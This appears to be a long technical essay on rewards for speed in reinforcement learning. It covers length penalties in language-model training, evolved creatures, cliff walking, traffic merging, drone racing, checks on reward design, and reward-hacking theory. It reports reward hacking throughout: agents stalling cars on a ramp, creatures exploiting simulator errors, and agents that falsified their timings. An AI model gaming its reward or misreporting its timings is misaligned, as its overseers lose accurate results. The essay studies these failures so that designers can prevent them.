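| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

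At step 400, the run with a weight of 0.01 had halved its token use and lost only one percentage point of accuracy. By step 800, the model was reasoning too little to solve many of the problems. The two runs that rewarded only short correct answers differed only in their random start, yet only one collapsed.

The paper traces the collapse to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group consists of two wrong answers, of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.01 times the answer's length divided by 8,192 tokens. Their rewards are about −0.0012 and −0.0024. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1 and −1, as large as those of a correct and a wrong answer in an evenly split group. The division cancels the 0.01 weight, so training pushes the model strongly towards the shorter answer, although both are wrong.

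The same thing happens when every answer in a group is correct. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, about 44% of its groups of 16 contain only correct answers. Rewards in those groups differ only because of length, so GRPO gives the longer correct answers negative advantages. This could explain why rewarding only short correct answers still led to collapse in one run.

Two parts of the paper's account need correcting. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9, although the paper describes the advantages as growing without limit when the lengths become nearly equal. The problem is that a difference of ten tokens can affect training as strongly as a difference of a thousand. The printed formula for the runs with weights of 0.01 and 0.10 also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, whereas the paper's explanation assumes the reverse. A separate run that did penalise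 long wrong answers fell to 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens, which fits the explanation better.

Collapse occurred in all eight runs in which the reward for wrong answers varied continuously with length, but in only one of the six that limited the length reward to correct answers or used a simple threshold. A threshold helps because all answers on the same side of it receive the same length reward, so shortening an answer that is already below the threshold does not increase its reward. The penalty in Apriel-Reasoner has a similar safeguard, since it is zero for any answer well below the maximum length.

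Penalising wrong answers for length does not always cause collapse. Nohara and colleagues tested ALP, a method that penalises every answer for its length, with a larger penalty on problems the model usually solves. One ALP run failed, but a repeat with the same settings succeeded.

Removing long wrong answers from training can also make a model's answers longer. Nohara and colleagues tested a method in which the model writes 16 answers and is trained only on the eight shortest. Its inventors had reported that it shortened answers, but in the new tests answers became longer. Nohara and colleagues suspect that the model never learned to avoid long wrong answers because the method had filtered them out. A safer design would keep wrong answers in training with their ordinary negative score and apply the length reward only to correct ones.

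*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* proposes ACOER, which does this and adds two controls. It measures each correct answer against a budget that follows the recent average length of correct answers, so the bonus does not keep growing as answers shrink. It also adjusts the weight of the bonus, cutting it by 5% per step if accuracy has fallen by more than two percentage points over the last 100 steps, and otherwise raising it by 2%. After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than at the start. Training on correctness alone also shortened responses, by 26%. Because training with the fixed bonus collapsed from one random start but not from another, many runs would be needed to establish how reliably these controls prevent collapse.

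### Easy and hard problems

An average can hide worse results on the hardest problems, so the table shows how the model trained with ACOER did at each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels.

| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2,814 | 603 |
| 2 | 95.6% | 96.7% | 3,266 | 845 |
| 3 | 91.4% | 92.4% | 4,374 | 1,580 |
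| 4 | 89.8% | 90.6% | 6,062 | 2,071 |
| 5 (hardest) | 78.4% | 74.6% | 8,404 | 3,986 |

The model cut its tokens by 79% on the easiest problems without losing accuracy. On the hardest problems it cut them by 53%, and its accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points, or about five problems. That difference is too small to be sure the loss is real, but a designer would expect any loss to appear first on the hardest problems.

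However, Nohara and colleagues trained models with several length penalties at different strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 24.7% accuracy with about 6,600 tokens per answer, compared with 19.5% when it was trained without a penalty and used more than 12,000. But on AIME 2025, the hardest of their mathematics tests, the same model's accuracy kept rising as its answers grew longer, from 13.3% to 21.5%.

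They also counted how often the model's most common answer to a problem was correct. This measure kept rising with length even where the accuracy of single answers had levelled off or fallen, because longer reasoning also made individual answers differ from the most common one more often. A user who samples many answers and takes the most common one may therefore benefit from a weaker length penalty than a user who takes the first answer.

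## Fast policies that break: creatures, grid worlds, traffic and racing

A length penalty can cost a language model accuracy on hard problems, and a test on hard problems reveals the loss. Other fast policies do well in every test that resembles their training and fail only when something changes. Three kinds of test can show that a policy is fragile:

- A longer run, which would have brought down the Hopper robots that lunged at the time limit.
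- A small disturbance, such as an occasional random move or a noisy sensor.
- A changed setting, such as a new track, a more accurate simulator or real hardware.

Each test should measure success at the intended task, because a policy can keep earning reward while failing at it. The test should also include a slower policy for comparison. If the same gust of wind brings down both a fast drone and a slow one, speed is probably not the cause.

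Much of the evidence is anecdotal. The stories about simulated creatures are researchers' own accounts and do not include failure rates. There are controlled comparisons for cliff walking, a traffic simulation and, in one study, racing drones, but the cliff-walking comparison varies the learning method rather than the reward.

### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims used simulated evolution to produce creatures made of connected blocks. A program scored each creature, kept the best ones and bred new ones from them with random changes. The score had the same role as a reward in reinforcement learning. When Sims first tried to evolve walking, the score was a creature's average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that instead of legs, the creatures evolved tall, rigid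 bodies that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

The formula doesn't weight early movement more heavily, because every trial lasted ten seconds. But a tall body starts with stored energy that it can turn into distance once, by falling, and in a short trial that fall can beat steady walking. If a fall carries a tower's centre 5 metres, it beats a walker moving at 0.4 metres per second, which covers 4 metres in ten seconds.

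| Period measured | Average speed of tower | Average speed of walker |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 seconds | 0.50 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| First 60 seconds | 0.08 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 10 seconds, starting after the fall | 0 m/s | 0.40 m/s |

The walker overtakes the tower after 12.5 seconds, so a longer trial removes this tower's advantage. Later generations could regain it by growing taller, unless the designer limits their size. Starting the measurement after the fall removes the advantage at any height. Sims did this by letting each creature settle, with its own forces switched off, before measuring its movement. For swimming, Sims did the opposite of early weighting and gave extra weight to speed in the final part of the test, so that a creature could not win with a single push at the start.

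A score based on a single moment has a similar weakness. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Typical creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then changed the score to how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground. Some creatures evolved into long poles with a heavy top that kicked off, fell head first and swung their foot into the air, which improved the score almost tenfold. Neither score depended on whether a creature landed safely or could jump again.

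Other fast creatures relied on errors in the simulator, and a changed setting would have revealed this. Some of Sims's swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that calculation errors built up and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. In a later project by Cheney and colleagues, soft robots shrank to a few cells because the simulator used longer time steps for small bodies. Between steps their lowest cells sank into the ground, and the force that corrected this made them vibrate and drift quickly. In both cases the researchers had to fix the simulation.

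Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for such stories and chose 32 from 90 submissions. The collection shows that selecting for speed can produce these bodies, but not how often. It gives no figures for walking before and after Sims's remedy.

### Walking along a cliff

Cliff walking, a standard textbook exercise, is simple enough that we can calculate how much an agent loses by hurrying. The agent moves on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten cells between them are a cliff. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and a step into the cliff carries a penalty of 100 and returns the agent to the start. The penalty per step is the only reason to prefer the shortest route, which takes 13 steps along the edge, to a detour along the top row, which takes 17.

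While it learns, the agent makes a random move 10% of the time, in any of four directions, so it has a 2.5% chance of moving in any particular wrong direction. The edge route has 11 places where one wrong move leads into the cliff: the ten cells above it and the start, which has the cliff on its right. The chance of falling at least once in an attempt is therefore about

1 − 0.975¹¹ ≈ 0.24

On the top route, only the start is one wrong move from the cliff.

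| Route | Steps | Chance of a fall per attempt | Score without random moves | Approximate average score with random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | 24% | −13 | −47 |
| Along the top | 17 | 2.5% | −17 | −20 |

The averages include the cost of starting again after a fall but leave out the few steps that harmless random moves waste.

Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and SARSA, both value a move by adding its immediate reward to the estimated score from the next cell. Q-learning assumes that the agent will make the best move next. SARSA uses the move the agent actually makes next, which is sometimes random, so its estimates for the edge cells include occasional falls. In the textbook's experiment, SARSA learned a longer, safer route than Q-learning, which learned the faster route along the edge but scored worse during training because its agent kept falling.

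Both agents received the same reward, so a time penalty can teach either haste or care, depending on whether the learner accounts for its own mistakes. If the random moves gradually stop, both methods end up taking the edge route, which is then correct. But a chance of about 0.4% of slipping at each exposed cell is enough to make the detour better on average, because the detour adds only 4 steps, while a fall lowers the total reward by more than 100.

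### Holding cars back to raise the average speed

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated a highway that cars join from a ramp. A model of human driving controlled most of the cars, and an agent controlled the acceleration of the others. The intended goal was mainly a short average commute, but the reward was based on the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small neural networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This kept the highway traffic moving and raised the average speed, but the average commute also got longer.

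An example with 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp shows how both can rise together.

| What the ramp car does | Speed of highway cars | Speed of ramp car | Average speed | Average time to cover 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | 27 m/s | 20 m/s | 26.7 m/s | 38 seconds |
| Waits for at least ten minutes | 30 m/s | 0 m/s | 28.6 m/s | Over 60 seconds |

A stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own small share, but its commute time grows without limit. Averaging speeds gives too little weight to long waits, much as averaging reward rates did. If the car waited for an hour, the average commute time would exceed 200 seconds, but the average speed would still be 28.6 metres per second. A longer run would therefore reveal the problem only if someone measured commute time. The policy is reward hacking even under training conditions, and no fragility test that measured only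 reward would detect it.

Pan and colleagues held the reward constant, varied the size of the network, and showed that a more capable agent can do more harm with the same reward. The behaviour changed abruptly, and the results of smaller networks gave little warning. Of 23 policies trained on average speed, one of the researchers labelled 7 as problematic. This proportion does not estimate how common the failure is, because the researchers chose the network sizes and left out ambiguous cases. Across four simulations, five of their nine imperfect rewards led to worse results on the intended goal.

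In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compared the rewards directly by also training an agent on commute time in the same traffic task. The table gives the median commute-time score over five runs, in thousands. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Human-like driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed, but kept close to human-like driving | −1.15 |
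| Trained on commute time | −0.93 |

The agent trained on average speed scored 25 times worse than the human-like driving. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to keep an agent close to that driving by penalising it for getting into situations that human-like drivers rarely encounter. This achieved 84% of the improvement from training on commute time itself. That figure is for the best of several penalty strengths, which would be harder to find without measuring commute time.

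Average speed had seemed a reasonable measure because, under human-like driving, higher speeds went with shorter commutes. This stopped being true once the agent waited indefinitely on a ramp, which human drivers almost never do. Pan and colleagues found that in their own agents' driving, higher speeds went with longer commutes. Checking a speed measure against ordinary behaviour can therefore make it look safer than it is for a trained agent.

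Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in many small artificial tasks, including a version of cliff walking in which the agent can slip. They trained agents on an imperfect reward and gradually increased how strongly training optimised it. In 19.3% of the experiments, the score on the true goal ended below an earlier peak. The drop was less severe for agents with low discount factors, perhaps because a short-sighted agent cannot exploit a faulty reward through a long plan. The rewards were random numbers with no term for speed, so the experiments do not show whether rewards for speed are riskier than other rewards.

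### Faster drones that were just as reliable

Drone racing tests speed and reliability together, because a drone that crashes does not finish. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) compared two rewards in simulation. The first included a progress reward at every step for getting closer to the next gate. The second rewarded only passing gates and completing laps, with small penalties for crashing and sharp turns. Each row of the table covers 50 runs of three laps.

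| Track | Reward | Average lap time | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | Progress | 4.76 s | 100% |
| Figure of eight | Gates and laps | 5.29 s | 100% |
| Complex track | Progress | 5.68 s | 98% |
| Complex track | Gates and laps | 6.42 s | 94% |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | Progress | No lap completed | 0% |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | Gates and laps | 5.72 s | 98% |
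| Complex track with obstacles | Progress | No lap completed | 0% |
| Complex track with obstacles | Gates and laps | 10.08 s | 0% |

The drones trained with the progress reward were 10% to 12% faster and at least as reliable without obstacles, but never completed a lap when there were obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues explain that the obstacles forced a drone to move away from the next gate before reaching it, which the progress reward penalises.

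The progress-trained drone probably failed on the complex track mainly because exploration was difficult: it had to lose reward before it could discover a way round. Discounting explains little of the failure. With γ = 0.99 and 50 decisions a second, a drone that regains a lost metre half a second later still recovers about 78% of the reward it lost. Excessive speed does not explain the failure either, because the drone had no collisions in 50 runs on that track.

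Pasumarti and colleagues also trained two drones against each other. Each received a reward of 10 for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first. The resulting policy beat the progress-trained drone in all 50 simulated races on the plain figure of eight and in 42 of 50 on the plain complex track. After its opponent crashed, its average speed fell from 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second and its top speed from 9.9 to 8.7. A drone in that position can collect the lap bonus just by finishing, so it gains less from taking risks.

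In simulation, neither the progress-trained policy nor the competitive one crashed on the plain figure of eight. In real flight, the progress-trained drone crashed more often than the competitive one, and its average speed differed more from its simulated speed, by 0.76 metres per second compared with 0.43. These figures come from only three races per track. Only one of the policies had trained with an opponent, so the progress reward may not be the cause of these differences. The competitive drone also crashed in all three real races against a drone it had not trained with, twice while clearly ahead.

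### A fast policy and a saturated sensor

In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe a drone that won an autonomous race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and beat three human champions. They trained six policies and named each after its best real-world time over two laps, from M16 (about 16 seconds) to M23. They report a clear trade-off between speed and robustness, but their results only partly support it. In simulation, with the drone's physical properties varied by up to 30%, all six policies completed about 90% of 100 runs. In real flight, M23 completed 88% of 43 flights and M17 completed 5 of 7.

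Both of M17's crashes happened because violent manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer beyond its 16 g limit, which corrupted the drone's estimate of its position. The simulation had not modelled such errors. Bahnam and colleagues replaced the faulty readings with predictions from a model of the drone, which fixed the problem without slowing it down. M17 then completed all three of its remaining flights.

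The reward's speed cap was 10 for the two slowest policies and 99 for M17, M18 and M19. The drone's top speed was 28 metres per second, so a cap of 99 was in effect no cap. But the six policies also differed in other parts of the reward, in network design and in how widely training varied the drone's properties, so comparing them does not show what the speed term contributed.

Seven flights are also too few to measure reliability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* reports lap time and success rate separately, but bases the success rate on only ten trials. A drone that crashes on 10% of laps has a 35% chance of completing ten in a row.

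The reliability a racing team needs depends on the contest. In the Abu Dhabi time trial, each team had 15 minutes and only its fastest run counted. If M17 finishes 5 flights in 7, it has a 98% chance of finishing at least one of three. In a knockout contest of three heats, it has only a 36% chance of finishing every heat, compared with 69% for M23. The true odds of winning are higher, because opponents crash too. A fragile policy can be the right choice for the time trial, where a crash uses up only one attempt, but not for the knockout, where a crash may lose the team the title.

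### What a crash costs the agent

Designers disagree about whether a racing reward needs a separate penalty for crashing. *E2E-Fly* (2026) removed parts of a drone's reward one at a time and found that a heavily weighted progress reward contributed most to successful racing. It also reports that collision penalties and completion bonuses steered the drone towards finishing safely. *SkyDreamer* (2025), also on drone racing, reports that collision penalties hindered learning and brought no benefit, because a crash already ended the episode and the drone lost all later reward.

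The implicit penalty for crashing, which is the loss of future reward, depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the rest of a long flight is worth about 100 steps of reward, or only 1.1 seconds of flying at *SkyDreamer*'s rate of 90 decisions a second. A designer who considers a wrecked drone worse than a second's lost progress needs a higher γ or an explicit penalty.

When each step carries a penalty, ending the episode early can instead encourage crashes, as with programs that fail on their first line. If a fall in cliff walking ended the episode and carried no more than the usual step penalty, the agent would do best to step off the cliff at once, scoring −1 instead of the −13 it would get by walking to the goal.

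Chung, the hobbyist who trained a DeepRacer car, found that a discount factor (γ) of 0.5 was enough for the car to learn within an hour at a top speed setting of 1. At higher settings, a low γ could leave the car spinning endlessly, and values of 0.8 or 0.9 were safer. At a setting of 4, the car accelerated so suddenly that it usually lost control within a few steps. These are one person's notes, without repeated runs, but they are consistent with the arithmetic of discounting. The car made about 15 decisions a second, so with γ = 0.5 a crash one second away has only about 0.003% of the weight of an immediate one.

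Chung concluded that stability probably mattered more than lap time in physical races, because the person racing the car can raise its speed by hand. One stable model took about 15 seconds per lap in simulation but could finish one within 9 seconds on a real track.

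## How to check a time-based reward against its goal

The faults in the drones, racing cars and traffic agents became apparent only after training. A designer can find many faults earlier by calculating the reward for a few imagined runs.

In this check, the car receives a reward of progress divided by steps at every step of the imaginary 100-unit lap, with no discounting. Each step lasts one second, and the episode ends when the car finishes, crashes or reaches 200 seconds. The designer wants the car to finish reliably and, if possible, quickly.

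### Why tuning by trial and error is a weak check

The usual method is to train an agent, watch it and adjust the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

Booth and colleagues tested this habit on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and its true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. It can't eat while thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. A reward function assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores.

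Changing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 almost completely changed the ranking of the reward functions. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Other changes to γ or the learning rate gave correlations of 0.04 to 0.12. One reward function led to a total score of about 94,000 over training with γ = 0.8 but only about 13,000 with γ = 0.99. A reward that works after much tuning may therefore work only with the γ and algorithm the designer used.

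Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to design a reward for this task, and 53% of them wrote one whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. The main cause was that 83% of the experts judged how good each situation was, whereas an agent maximises its total reward. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 on most steps, even though each number seems reasonable.

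Progress divided by steps has the same weakness. At any single step, the car that has driven faster gets more reward, and the problem is visible only in the totals.

### Ranking a few runs by hand

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simple test. The designer picks two runs, one of which people would agree is better, and checks that the better run has the higher total reward, or return. The researchers compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Seven of nine published driving rewards gave the crashing car the higher return.

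The table applies the test to five laps.

| Run | Designer's rank | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Speed 2, finishes in 50 seconds | 1 | 100 |
| Speed 1, finishes in 100 seconds | 2 | 100 |
| Speed 2 to halfway, then stops until the limit | 3 (tied) | 153 |
| Parked until the limit | 3 (tied) | 0 |
| Speed 2 to halfway, then crashes | 5 | 50 |

The car that stops halfway has the highest return, because its average falls only slowly while it stands still. Crashing also earns a higher return than staying parked.

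Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The five laps form ten pairs, with P = 5, Q = 3, X = 1 and Y = 1, so the score is 2/9, or 0.22.

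A designer should also look at which pairs disagree, because two rewards can have the same score but different faults. If the car instead receives the change in its average speed at each step, the five returns are 2, 1, 0.25, 0 and 2, and the score is again 0.22. Stopping halfway no longer earns more than finishing, but a crash halfway now earns as much as the fastest lap.

Choosing runs that show clearly different behaviour matters more than having many runs. In the hungry-and-thirsty task, scores from 12 well-chosen runs agreed closely with scores from 1,200. The coefficient also helped eleven practitioners choose the better of two rewards, raising their accuracy from 65% to 93%.

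A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), gave practitioners the harder task of choosing eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs when the practitioners had seen the coefficient, and in 20% when they had not. The two groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Those who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

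### How many seconds is a failure worth?

A reward can rank every run correctly and still accept too much risk. Knox and colleagues test this with an indifference point, the success rate at which a risky choice is worth exactly as much as a safe one. Suppose a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Driving and parking have equal value when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes almost once in every six trips. None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest accepted about 2,000 times that driver's crash rate. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.

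Suppose the car finishes 95% of its laps, in 50 seconds each. The same calculation shows how many seconds per lap it must save to make up for the reward it loses if it finishes only 94%. The table lists the results. A failure earns 0 except in the first two rows.

| Reward | Seconds that offset one extra failure in 100 |
|---|---|
| Progress divided by steps, at every step | No saving is enough |
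| Average speed, once at the end, even after a crash | 0 |
| Average speed, for finished laps only | 0.5 |
| 1 for finishing, discounted at γ = 0.99 | 1.1 |
| MiniGrid's linear decline, limit of 200 | 1.8 |
| 1 for finishing, plus up to 0.4 for speed | 6.9 |

In the first row, no time saving is enough because every steady lap earns 100, whatever its speed. In the second, crashing doesn't reduce the reward, because a car that crashes halfway has the same average speed as one that finishes. The bonus in the last row is 0.4 × (1 − T/200) for a lap of T seconds.

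To check these figures, the designer needs an independent estimate of the time saving that would justify a given rise in the failure rate. If a crash takes ten minutes to repair, maximising successes per unit of time gives 6.8 seconds. The speed bonus of 0.4 comes close to that, while the other rewards that favour speed justify the same rise for much smaller savings. The bonus also matches for a much worse driver: at a success rate of 50%, it gives 13.3 seconds, and the calculation from repair time gives 13.0.

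### Policies that should score badly

An agent may find behaviour that no designer would list among sensible runs, so the next check scores the laziest and most reckless policies available. The rewards in the last two columns both give 1 for finishing. One subtracts 0.01 per second, and the other adds the speed bonus and subtracts 0.1 for a crash.

| Policy | Progress divided by steps | Average speed, once at the end | Finish, minus time | Finish, plus speed bonus |
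|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast lap | 100 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Crash in the first second | 2 | 2 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Crash halfway | 50 | 2 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Sprint to halfway, then stop | 153 | 0.25 | −2 | 0 |
| Sprint, then stop just before the line | 235 | 0.49 | −2 | 0 |

A reward of progress divided by steps fails worst when the car waits two units from the finish. The car waits because crossing the line would end its rewards. Discounting at γ = 0.99 does not fix this, since waiting still gives a return of 129, compared with 79 for finishing.

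Rewarding average speed at the end gives an immediate crash as much as the fastest lap. With the time penalty, an immediate crash scores higher than any lap longer than 101 seconds. Only the last reward ranks the fast lap highest and both crashes lowest.

Knox and colleagues suggest a similar test for an agent that is already trained. The designer takes a run with bad behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the returns. For the car that waits before the line, the edited run crosses at once and its return is 100 instead of 235, so the reward encouraged the waiting.

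Bonuses for partial progress need this test too. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an agent that must pass through an intermediate stage, at a cost of 1 per step, to reach a goal worth 20. After each success it must wait a long time before trying again. If the wait is about 100 steps, repeating the cycle earns about 0.19 per step. If a designer instead gives the agent 1 per step at the intermediate stage to encourage it, staying there forever earns 1 per step, while completing the cycle earns only about 0.21. An agent that maximises average reward will therefore stay, and its average under the true reward is −1, the worst possible.

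### Longer runs, separate figures and a protected clock

After training, a longer test run can expose stalling as well as fragile policies, if the designer records success and time separately. A reward that grows with the time limit while the car finishes no laps is a clear sign of stalling. For example, the car waiting at the line earns 235 when the limit is 200 seconds and 460 when it is 2,000 seconds, without finishing a lap in either run.

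Averaging lap times over finished laps only can hide failures. Suppose one car finishes 95 of 100 laps in 50 seconds each, and another finishes 80 of 100 in 40 seconds each. The second has the lower average time, but if every unfinished lap ends in a crash at the halfway point that takes ten minutes to repair, the first car needs 83 seconds of total time per finished lap and the second needs 195.

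Success rates are also easier to compare across tasks than rewards that depend on a time limit. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) uses success rates to compare agents on a series of MiniGrid tasks. The policy that scored best on one task was often not the best starting point for learning another, so a record lap on the training track is weak evidence of how well an agent will do on a new one.

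If the designer has added rewards to guide learning, Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the return with and without those rewards. They were confident that 13 of 19 published driving rewards included such guidance. They studied eight of those papers closely, and none clearly separated the guidance from the goal.

The timer also has to be protected from the agent, since some agents falsified their timings when they could. The evaluator should run it in a separate program that the agent cannot change, start it before the agent's code loads, and stop it only once a checker has confirmed the result. For the car, the simulator should count elapsed time. If the reward instead counts the agent's decisions, and the agent can choose how long to hold each one, it can halve the count by holding each decision twice as long, without driving any faster.

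### Scoring fast and slow agents in the same time

When agents differ greatly in speed, a total score can also rank a fast agent that guesses at random above slower, more accurate ones. Hernández-Orallo's *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* (2010) gives the example of students who have half an hour to do as many exercises as they like. One gets 10 right out of 15, another gets 4 out of 5, and a third answers 5,000 at random and gets 50 right.

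Giving speed less weight does not solve the problem. Suppose the score is accuracy multiplied by the square root of the number of answers per hour. The student with 10 out of 15 scores 3.7. A program that gets one answer in a thousand right beats that score by giving about 7 million answers in the half hour. Hernández-Orallo points out that for any measure that rises with speed, some very fast and very poor agent will win.

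Dividing the total reward by the number of answers removes the advantage of speed, but it lets an agent raise its score by stopping while it is ahead. If each guess wins or loses 1 with equal probability, an agent that guesses at random but chooses well when to stop can expect an average of about 0.58 per guess, even though each guess has an expected value of zero.

Hernández-Orallo's alternative has two parts. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the task is balanced so that random behaviour earns 0 on average. The score is then the average reward per action, but it counts fewer actions the longer the agent has been idle. If an agent has taken n actions, the last of them at time t, and the test ends at time τ, the score uses only the first

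n × t/τ

actions, rounded down. An agent that takes 60 actions in ten minutes and then stops has all 60 counted if the test ends there. If the test ends after 20 minutes, only the first 30 count, and after an hour only the first 10. Eventually none count and the score is 0. The agent must not know when the test will end.

The measure meets 11 of Hernández-Orallo's 12 criteria. It fails the other because an agent can still gain by timing its actions, for example by pausing after a lucky streak. The measure also barely rewards speed itself, so a designer who needs fast work still has to report time separately.

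### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a reward is safe to maximise. A proof would have to show that the reward is unhackable, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define the term in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy, the reward that stands in for the true goal, is unhackable if no policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true goal, though ties on either are allowed.

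Suppose a person wants a robot to clean three equally important rooms, one of which is an attic. A proxy that rewards cleaning two of the rooms equally and ignores the third is unhackable, because it never scores a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the person would prefer the two clean rooms.

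These robots either clean a room or don't. But Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can choose actions at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true goal does or give them all the same return.

Even a small speed bonus can make the proxy rank drivers differently from the goal. Suppose the designer cares only about finishing, and the proxy gives 1 for a finished lap plus a bonus of 0.001 × (1 − T/200), where T is the lap time in seconds. A slow driver always finishes in 100 seconds and earns 1.0005. A fast driver finishes in 50 seconds but crashes once in 10,000 laps, and earns about 1.00065 on average. The fast driver scores higher on the proxy despite finishing less often. This can happen however small the bonus is, because a fast driver who crashes rarely enough will still score higher. If the designer does value speed, the proxy has to trade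 speed against failure at exactly the rate the designer would.

The result is less restrictive if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is then always an unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor ranks all policies equally. They also call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts tiny reversals in ranking and policies that training would never find. A hackable proxy may therefore cause no trouble in practice.

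Laidlaw and colleagues use a more practical standard, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also adopts. They count a proxy as hacked if it correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour, but maximising it gives a worse true result than that behaviour did. Progress divided by steps fails even this test. Among drivers who keep a steady speed and sometimes crash, it correlates with finishing, because a full lap earns 100 and half a lap earns 50. But an agent that maximises it stops before the line, so it does worse than any ordinary driver who ever finishes.

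### What reward distances miss about time

A designer who has two candidate rewards may want to measure how much they differ. Comparing their numbers directly is misleading, since doubling a reward changes every number and no preference. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores such differences. EPIC first rewrites each reward in a standard form, which removes any potential-based shaping, a kind of added guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged. It then calculates the correlation c between the two rewritten rewards over a chosen set of situations and actions. The distance is

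√((1 − c)/2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

EPIC needs no training, but its standard form can use transitions that never occur in the task. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that a reward learned from data may be wrong about those transitions, and proposes a distance that uses the task's dynamics.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) presents a family of distances between rewards with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance is 0 only if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by maximising one reward instead of the other. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random small tasks, a STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates can be noisy in larger tasks. On a simulated robot arm, the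 estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, although an opposite reward was further away, at 1.71.

Neither distance directly measures a change in discount factor, because each calculation uses the same γ for both rewards. In the earlier example of the quick and careful plans, where success earns 1, the careful plan is better at γ = 0.99 and the quick plan is better at γ = 0.98. The reward function is the same in both cases, so the distance is 0.

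The designer can make the change visible by putting it into the reward. If γ stays at 0.99 and the agent observes a clock, multiplying each reward by (0.98/0.99)^t gives the same returns as discounting at 0.98. The original and multiplied rewards rank the two plans differently, so a STARC distance between them is above 0. The agent must also observe the clock before either distance can evaluate a reward divided by elapsed time. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is simpler to use here because it compares returns, which include whatever discount factor the designer applies.

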